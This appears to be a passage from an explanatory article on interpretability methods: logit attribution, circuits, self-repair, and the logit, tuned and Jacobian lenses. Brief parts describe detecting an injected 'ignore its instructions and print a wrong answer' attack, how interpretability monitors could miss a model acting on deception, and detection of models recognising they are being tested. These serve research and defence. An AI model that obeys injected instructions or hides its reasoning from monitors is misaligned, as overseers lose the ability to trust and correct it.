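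The full circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced all the other heads' outputs with their averages and left the feed-forward layers intact, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. The researchers also predicted from the circuit that the model would struggle if both names occurred twice. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, it was 0.4%.

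The circuit failed a stricter test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contained every head the model uses for the task, both removals should have similar results. The results were similar for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The study also left the feed-forward layers largely unexplained.

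### From the prompt to the prediction

Attribution graphs extend the bookkeeping from the last step to the whole computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced them in *Circuit Tracing*. A graph starts at the tokens of the prompt and ends at the logits of the likeliest next tokens. Both ends are anchors, readable items to which researchers can tie quantities inside the model. To fill in the middle, the researchers proceed as follows:

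1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers with features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer's output and to those of all later layers.
2. They run the prompt and hold the attention patterns and the normalization scales at their values from that run. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce becomes an "error" node.
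3. They compute how much each node adds to the input of every later one. With attention and scales fixed, these amounts simply add up, as they do in direct logit attribution.
4. They remove the nodes that contribute little to the chosen logits, and people label the features that remain.

A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies this to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from " Dallas" to features related to Texas, which combine with features related to capitals and lead to the logit for " Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used this path.

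The error nodes are a weakness because they mark parts of the computation that nobody has explained. Fixing the attention patterns is also a weakness, because the graph then can't explain why the model attends where it does. In the indirect-object task, the second "John" matters mostly because it changes where the name-mover heads attend. The graph can therefore show that information from "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the model picked "Mary".

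Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does without the imitation network and its errors. He keeps the original weights and freezes three things at their values for one prompt: the normalization scales, the attention weights, and the nonlinear part of each activation function. What remains is linear, so the model's output vector y is a sum with one matrix per input token:

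y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

Here xᵢ is the starting vector of token i. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. At 32-bit precision, the sum reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Taking the dot product of each term with u_t would split a token's logit among the tokens of the prompt, with almost no remainder.

The matrices also seem to have a fairly simple structure. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model's top prediction is "most". Golden broke the matrices for this prompt down into their strongest directions and matched these to tokens. The output directions matched candidates for the next token, such as "most" and "one", and the input directions matched "bridge" and "Marin", along with some tokens that had no clear relation to the prompt.

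This near-exactness holds for only one prompt. Golden has to compute new matrices for every prompt, and one prompt's matrices don't describe the model's behaviour on even slightly different inputs. Each matrix also depends on the entire prompt. A token that affects the answer by changing another token's matrix gets no credit for that effect, so the second "John" would be undervalued here too.

### Parts that act through other parts

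McGrath and colleagues distinguish three effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change that comes only through later components responding. The total effect is the change when everything can respond. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect, while ablation measures the total effect. In the model they studied, the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

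*reward-lens* (2026) suggests that the gap between attribution and patching can be large. It compares them on reward models, which output a single score for the quality of an answer instead of logits. In a reward model called Skywork, attribution for one pair of answers ranked the last three feed-forward layers (31, 30 and 29) highest. Patching ranked feed-forward layers 0 and 1 and attention layer 0 highest, and patching the late layers had almost no effect.

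Every later layer depends on layer 0, so disturbing it probably damages nearly any task. Its high score therefore doesn't mean that it contains the model's idea of a helpful answer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues likewise found that the first feed-forward layer was the only one whose removal alone badly hurt performance. A high score under patching may show that a part is generally necessary but reveal little about what it does.

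*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) makes a finer comparison by patching all 1,600 heads of a language model, one at a time, for ten decisions about one document. Direct attribution scores were uncorrelated with the patching results. Direct attribution ranked two heads in the final layer correctly, but it gave a head in layer 30 a score of only 0.05. That head's importance under patching was 0.27, close to the 0.31 of one of the final-layer heads. One document is a small sample, but this error is expected, since a head in layer 30 can also affect the output through the several layers after it.

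Direct contributions are more informative when researchers also check where in the prompt they come from. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its contribution can be divided among individual positions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) identifies heads that retrieve a fact from a long text by selecting those whose contribution to the right answer comes from the passage stating the fact. Replacing the top 50 of these heads with their average output reduced the score to nearly zero in most of the models. Other heads contributed strongly to the right answer from elsewhere in the text, but ablating them did no harm. The size of a head's direct contribution, even to the correct token, was therefore a poor guide on its own to whether the model needed that head.

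Researchers can also pass credit backwards through the layers, not only across the last step. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this for the indirect-object task on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. Its scores for 1,024 heads correlated at 0.80 with those from exact patching, and the two methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads. The method misses heads that make the right name less likely, so it can't replace patching entirely.

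Even a correct list of contributions may be too long to use. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that writes formulas to fit data, and reports that direct attribution selected far more components than the task needed, with no clear cutoff. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) estimates that an ordinary transformer spreads the attribution for one token over about a thousand small pieces. He trains models whose units behave like simple logical operations and discourages them from being active together. This shortens the list to a few named operations, but he hasn't measured how much worse it makes the model perform on unfamiliar inputs.

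### Credit that a later layer cancels

Attribution treats what a component writes as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is badly wrong. The head is in the first layer of GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. To follow its output b through the network, they measured how much of it the residual stream a contained at each stage:

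(a · b) / (b · b)

This ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer, then fell almost to zero in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output. These later heads were evidently responding to the early one, because when the researchers prevented them from reading its output, 91% of that output was still in the stream after the attention step, compared with 12% in a normal run.

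A possible reason is that the stream has only 512 dimensions in this model, so removing information that later layers no longer need would make room for more.

As a result, attribution assigns two large credits that mostly cancel. The researchers wrote four prompts to show how misleading this can be. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives " bottom" a higher probability than " top", and direct attribution gives the first-layer head a substantial share of the credit. They then fed that head unrelated text from 300 random samples. Its apparent contribution to " bottom" didn't change, so that contribution couldn't have depended on the prompt. The head's output happened to line up with the row for " bottom". Other heads with high scores lost them under the same test.

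Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that accidental alignments cancel out, and checking the results with patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, but a broader study suggests that the problem occurs in other models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was around −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and unrelated vectors score close to 0.

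The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and emerged during training. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Layers completely cancelled the previous layer's output along some directions but reinforced it along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly.

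GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the indirect-object study may have used a model whose individual contributions are easier to interpret without accounting for corrections than those in newer models. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test logit attribution itself, so it's unclear how much the corrections distort it. They expect cross-layer transcoders to handle the corrections better, because one feature can write to several layers and therefore represent both a proposal and its removal.

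### Parts that compensate

Ablation is the usual check on attribution, but it can understate a component's contribution because other components may compensate for its removal. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, performed the same function in their place.

When part of a language model is ablated, later layers can partly compensate for the loss. Researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with damage. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. After the loss of an attention layer,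 a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the logit of the top token, reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

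For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In tests on a million tokens of text, self-repair appeared in many of the later heads of several models, but it was very irregular. A model could compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all for losing the same head on another, and sometimes it did better without the head.

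Attribution and ablation can therefore give different results and both be correct. Attribution measures what the head wrote in the actual run, while ablation measures whether the model can still produce the output without that head. Attribution is usually more useful for explaining a single answer, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs ablation. The results agree more closely when researchers remove the head's backups along with it, or measure how the later components change.

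Attribution is sometimes a better choice than replacing a component's output. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the attention heads that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. If a researcher replaces the output of a head that detects the contradiction with its output on a consistent prompt, there is no contradiction left to resolve, so the detecting head appears to be the one that resolves it. Attribution avoids this error because it doesn't change the model's run.

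Ablation results also depend on how the ablation is implemented. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) compares two implementations of "set this head to zero" on a copying task. Their results for 144 heads were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. The paper traces the difference to a fault in the simpler implementation. It recommends testing the chosen heads on new data and against random heads from the same layers. A low correlation between attribution and ablation could thus reflect a faulty ablation, so the reliability of published comparisons depends on how well the patching was done.

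### Confidence without a favourite token

Some of the compensation needs no other component at all. It comes from σ. If σ is the scale before an ablation and σ′ the scale after it, and no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × (change in direct contribution)

In an invented example, suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02. Losing the head's contribution lowers the logit by 0.51, but the slightly smaller divisor raises the whole logit by 0.3, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair arises this way. Setting a head's output to zero affects the scale particularly strongly, so they compare it with substituting the head's average output or its output on other text.

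Training also appears to produce neurons specialised for using the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output weights but write mostly in directions that W_U maps close to zero. They therefore contribute very little directly to any token's logit, but the length they add to the residual stream increases σ, which shrinks all the logits together.

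In the earlier softmax example, logits of 3, 2 and 0 gave probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If an entropy neuron doubles σ, the logits become 1.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 55%, 33% and 12%. The order is the same, but the probability is spread much more evenly. Direct logit attribution would show almost no effect from the neuron, because it holds σ fixed and the neuron acts only through σ.

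Researchers can detect neurons that act through the scale σ by ablating them twice, once with σ frozen and once with σ free to change. If the effect appears only in the second run, it came through the scale. Comparing the logits of any two tokens would not reveal these neurons, because they don't raise one token's logit relative to another's. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons act on the logits directly, but their effect is spread across the whole vocabulary, and comparing two equally common names would miss it.

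## Can the model's intermediate states be read as words?

Direct logit attribution explains a finished prediction. To find out what a model has computed partway through, researchers use vocabulary readouts, the ranked lists of tokens that W_U gives for an internal vector. The three main kinds can give different lists for the same vector because each measures something different about it.

### The logit lens

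The simplest readout applies the model's final step early:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

where hₗ is the vector after layer l. The result is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. The scores are also a running total of direct logit attribution. They add up the direct contributions of all components so far, with the divisor taken from hₗ instead of h_final. The logit lens therefore shares a weakness with attribution, since it counts contributions that a later layer will cancel.

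*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, testing it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first showed "million" and then a comma, though the real next word was "billion". Typically, the earliest layers produced nonsense, later layers produced words of roughly the right kind and then good guesses, and the last layers refined those guesses.

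A model's intermediate states aren't guaranteed to be readable as words. A model could rotate every vector between one layer and the next and still compute the same function, but the logit lens would then produce gibberish. GPT-2's states are readable, and nostalgebraist suggests two reasons. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also encourages the model to spread a computation over many small steps.

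The lens can also miss information that the model must have. In one prompt, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". The word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers, even though the model needed some record of it all along. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows only some of what is going on inside the model.

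### Training a correction

The plain lens failed on several models released soon after GPT-2. nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found the same for BLOOM and OPT 125M in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In more than half the layers of those two models, the lens's top token was often just the input token.

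Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. The later layers' additions don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts every readout. The coordinates also drift, and vectors from layers far apart vary along different directions. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The vector bₗ makes up for the missing additions, and the matrix Aₗ converts from the layer's coordinates to the final ones. Both start out changing nothing. Training then adjusts them to reduce the mismatch between the readout q and the model's actual output distribution p:

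mismatch = sum over tokens of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The model itself stays fixed, as does W_U. Training all the corrections for a model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models, a family of open models built for research. It was also less biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens so consistently that its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By contrast, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

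A trained correction could pick up patterns that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output, then ablated them in the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens correlated at 0.89 with its effect on the model. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model.

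Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect attacks. They added a message to multiple-choice questions that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. A detector that used the lens to track each possible answer's probability through the layers recognised the attack almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a detector that measured how unusual a middle-layer vector was, without converting it to tokens, did just as well on those five. Detecting the attack on those tasks therefore didn't require readable tokens, though the tokens would help someone see what the attack had changed.

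### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens predicts the model's likely output from a vector inside the model, so it is poorly suited to finding intermediate steps.

Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number, so a middle layer may represent a spider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final output gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "spider" 0.001. A readout that gives "spider" 0.5 and "8" 0.4 has a mismatch of about 0.72, while one that copies the final output has a mismatch of zero. So whenever the vector holds enough information to guess the answer, training favours a correction that shows "8" rather than "spider".

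In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the output instead of that step. They found it less useful for inspecting such steps than even the plain logit lens. The tuned lens is still better for finding out how early a model's prediction becomes fixed.

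### The Jacobian lens

The correction that Gurnee and colleagues propose is based on cause and effect. Nudge the vector at one position in layer l slightly, and the final vectors at that position and all later ones will change slightly too. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the final vector's coordinate i per unit of change in coordinate j of hₗ. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average of such matrices:

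Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The average covers 1,000 prompts from text resembling the model's training data and yields one matrix, Jₗ, for each layer. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

A small invented example shows the effect of the matrix. Suppose vectors have two numbers, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for " the" and (0, 1) for " spider". A middle layer holds the vector (1, 0), which the logit lens reads as " the". But when the first coordinate rises by 1, the later layers change the final vector by (0.2, 2) on average. The J-lens therefore turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 2), and the top token becomes " spider".

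Averaging over many prompts should dilute the effects specific to each prompt and preserve those they share. For example, a representation of a spider might make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "venom" more likely in a question about bites. In both contexts, it also makes the model more likely to use the word "spider" at some point.

| Readout | Step before norm and W_U | Question it answers |
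|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | What would the model predict if the remaining layers added nothing? |
| Tuned lens | Aₗhₗ + bₗ, trained to match the output | What will the model probably predict, judging from this vector? |
| J-lens | Jₗhₗ, averaged over prompts | Which tokens does this vector tend to make more likely, now or later? |

The average over present and later outputs may mostly reflect the present ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest effects are those of a vector on the output at its own position and those involving a few particular positions. The paper treats the remaining pairs of positions as noise and proposes leaving them out. Gurnee and colleagues also tried counting only effects on the present position and got qualitatively the same results.

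The J-lens assigns each token a direction in every layer, which is the token's row of the matrix W_U Jₗ. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small push in this direction also raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. The same direction can therefore be used to read a concept or to add it.

### A spider in Gemma

*J-Space* runs the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has".

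The logit lens gives generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" at the lower layers shown. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, the list of tokens shifts towards body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

"Spiders" would be an odd word to put after "has", so the J-lens shows more here than a guess at the next token. It also shows the steps in a sensible order, with the animal before its body parts. But the logit lens also shows the spider, a few layers later, without any fitting. The article doesn't include the tuned lens. Its training would probably push it towards "eight" or "legs".

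This is only one prompt, and anyone reading the lists already knows to look for a spider. Nobody intervened on Gemma here, so the example doesn't show that the model used the representation to reach "eight".

Anthropic's examples on Claude include concepts even less related to the surrounding text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers it changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

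In the arithmetic example "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed the result of each step in order. It ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the network, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching showed that each number also affected the computation at around the depth where it appeared in the readout.

### Noise in the first third

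In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable. No small group of tokens stands out, and the top token seems to change almost at random from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations.

The lens may fail at this depth. It replaces all the remaining layers with a single matrix, and this approximation probably gets worse the more layers it replaces. If the later layers respond to the same early vector very differently in different prompts, averaging over prompts could also obscure a concept that is present in each prompt.

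Or the early layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, because it needs several layers to combine the current token with its context.

An experiment that measured activations without the J-lens gives some support to the second explanation. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and replaced the country name's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, which they varied gradually from one country to the other. In early layers, the activation also changed gradually. From about 38% of the way through the network, close to where J-lens readouts become meaningful, the activation stayed close to its value for one country and then switched abruptly to its value for the other. The model's processing seems to change at that depth, but the experiment can't rule out that concepts exist earlier in a form the J-lens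 fails to detect.

In the last layers, Jₗ approaches the identity matrix because few or no layers remain. The J-lens and the logit lens therefore agree, and both show the token the model is about to output.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

To test whether Claude uses the concepts that the J-lens displays, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. They take the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and compute how much of each the vector contains:

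c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for the fact that the two directions aren't at right angles. They then swap the two numbers and put the result back:

h ← h + V(swap(c) − c)

If c was (4, 0.5), for example, it becomes (0.5, 4). The rest of the vector stays exactly as it was.

When they applied this swap at every position of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer, so the model evidently used its representation of the spider to find the number of legs.

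Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer directly, which could happen because the "spider" direction might already contain some of "8" and the "ant" direction some of "6". They compared the animal swap with a swap of the two answers, applying each at different depths. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

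Swapping one readable concept for another doesn't always change the model's answer as intended. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, the swap made the intended new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This would very rarely happen by chance, because the new answer has to be more likely than every other token in the vocabulary.

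The same technique works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme must have influenced the words leading up to it.

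### France, China and 192 trials

Replacing one animal in one question shows that a single computation uses the representation. To test whether different computations use the same one, Gurnee and colleagues took several prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap of "France" for "China" in each. The answers changed to those for China every time.

The researchers then repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, they wrote four kinds of question and made 12 different swaps, for a total of 192 trials. The right answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 trials, or 40%. When they doubled the strength of the swap, this rose to 101, or 53%.

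The France example is among the more successful cases, because swaps worked best for countries. They worked poorly for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. For numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest either that the model calculates with small integers in some other way or that its working representation of them doesn't align with the directions for number tokens. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a concept plays no role.

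### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

In the Spanish passage described earlier, the J-lens showed a concept that the model didn't always need. "Spanish" appeared at similar rates in all the tasks, including those where swapping it for "French" had no effect, such as noticing a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the passage.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks didn't move.

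They then asked the model directly how long the lines were. Numbers now appeared at 20 positions in the passage, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed it from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages. The model had the same information in every task, but that information was readable only when the model had to state it or reason with it.

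This makes a word's absence from a readout hard to interpret. If a safety researcher looks for "deception" in the J-lens and doesn't find it, the model isn't representing deception in that form, but it could still be acting on it through a route that, as with the line breaks, leaves no words in the readout.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, suggests that the J-lens is meant to show what a model is computing internally, while the other two lenses show what it will predict. The spider and arithmetic examples support part of this claim, but the J-lens is built from effects on output tokens, so it is best at finding the parts of a computation that the model could put into words.

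Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, but kept those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it no longer had to carry the intermediate results internally.

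### Tests by others

These results on Claude come from its developer, Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat them because Claude's weights aren't public. They can test the method on open models using code that Anthropic released. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, also offers the J-lens for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. In its demonstration of the web-spinner question on a Qwen model, the top entry is also "spiders". *JLence* is a reimplementation that runs on a laptop, and its Jacobians match the effects of actual small nudges to within 1–2%, which checks the calculation but not what the resulting words mean.

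Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. His review also appears in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. According to the collection's introduction, he independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. He thinks the J-lens finds something significant. He is more cautious about the comparison with a "global workspace", a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain, and warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact. The spider experiment does not depend on that comparison.

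*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens on another open model, Minerva-7B. It counts the prompts for which each lens finds a token that the model represents internally but suppresses in its output.

| Depth in the network | Found by J-lens | Found by logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

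The J-lens does slightly better than the logit lens throughout the model. In the earliest layers, it succeeded on six prompts where the logit lens failed and failed on four where the logit lens succeeded, so the difference is probably noise. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, all four disagreements favoured the J-lens. In the same study, intervening on the model with the direction of the suppressed token corrected 11 answers, while a random direction and the direction of an unrelated token corrected none.

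This fits Anthropic's own account, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though somewhat less reliably and mainly in later layers. Someone who wants a quick look at a model may not need the J-lens.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored the J-lens and the logit lens by rank, with 0 as the best possible score. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. At the first layer, it scored 2,759 and the logit lens scored 43. Common tokens get a built-in boost, but correcting for this didn't change which lens was ahead. GPT-2 favours the logit lens, which nostalgebraist developed on it, and is far smaller than Claude. The result still counts against treating the J-lens as an improvement for every model.

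A harder test is whether readouts predict what a model will do. Anthropic had reported that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in the J-lens when Claude seems to recognise that it is in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict whether a model would output a particular marker. It evaluated these predictions using AUC, the probability that a case with the marker scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

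| Test set | Anthropic's readout | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |

On a fourth set, even the extended list was close to chance. Over all four, the median was 0.531 for Anthropic's readout and 0.717 for the extended list. The activations were the same, and only the way of scoring the words differed. A researcher still has to decide which words in a ranked list of tokens count as signs of a concept, even though the list looks self-explanatory. Someone who makes that choice after seeing the results can easily find a pattern that won't hold up on new data.

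### Readouts for non-experts

If intermediate states are readable as words, people without technical training should be able to learn something from them. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool to let them try. The tool shows logit lens readouts in a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, which patches the corresponding activation.

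In the main example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A user takes the layer 20 vector at "Tower" from a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The readout of that vector ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When the user puts the vector in place of the one at the last token of "Colosseum", the model answers "Paris". This tests whether the information in a readable cell affects the model's answer.

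Lincroft and colleagues chose the plain logit lens because the other two lenses have to be fitted to each model. A fitted lens also adds a step that the model doesn't perform, and the tool would have to include an explanation of it.

Before the tool was built, 13 philosophy graduate students at a workshop used the logit lens through a programming notebook. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers. The model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The model seems to have computed a stereotyped answer and then dropped it, but the student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this. Several participants wanted a way to check whether the model used what the lens displayed.

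The main study randomly assigned 61 people without an AI background to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how transformers work. Afterwards they answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
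| Topics where people rated themselves above their score | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The difference in test scores was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. That rules out a sizeable advantage for PatchLens on this test. PatchLens users experimented far more, though this may be because their tool showed nothing until they ran a prompt, while Transformer Explainer displayed a ready-made example. PatchLens users complained mostly about operating the interface, and Transformer Explainer users mostly about jargon.

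The self-ratings suggest that words on a screen can make people feel they understand more than they do, but the researchers didn't test this difference statistically. The questions also covered how language models produce text in general, and none required participants to interpret a readout. It is still unknown whether non-experts can tell a meaningful list of tokens from a misleading one.

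## Can weights and learned features be labelled with tokens?

The logit lens and the J-lens decode a vector that a model computes for one prompt. The output weights of a neuron and the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature are vectors of the same dimension, but they don't change from prompt to prompt. If W_U turned them into meaningful lists of tokens, researchers could label a part of the model once and reuse the label everywhere. However, tokens can describe either the inputs that activate a neuron or feature or the effect it then has on the output, and these two labels don't always match.

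### Two labels for one unit

Neuron i in a feed-forward layer has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. In the simplest design, leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is:

FeedForward(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input vector determines when the neuron is active, and the output vector determines what it then writes. This resembles looking up an entry in a memory, so researchers call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value.

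An input-based label comes from text:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the unit's activation at every token.
2. Keep the passages with the highest activations, often with a few weaker ones for comparison.
3. Have a person or a language model describe what the passages have in common.

An output-based label comes from the weights:

1. Take the unit's output vector v. For a sparse autoencoder feature, this is its direction d.
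2. Compute W_U norm(v), which gives one score per token.
3. Sort the tokens. The unit promotes those at the top and suppresses those at the bottom.
4. Describe what the tokens at each end have in common.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature whose input and output labels differ. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes words about war. The two labels make sense together because English has phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher who had only the input label would expect strengthening the feature to make the model talk about business, while one who had only the output label would be puzzled to find it active in a company report.

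### Reading neurons by hand

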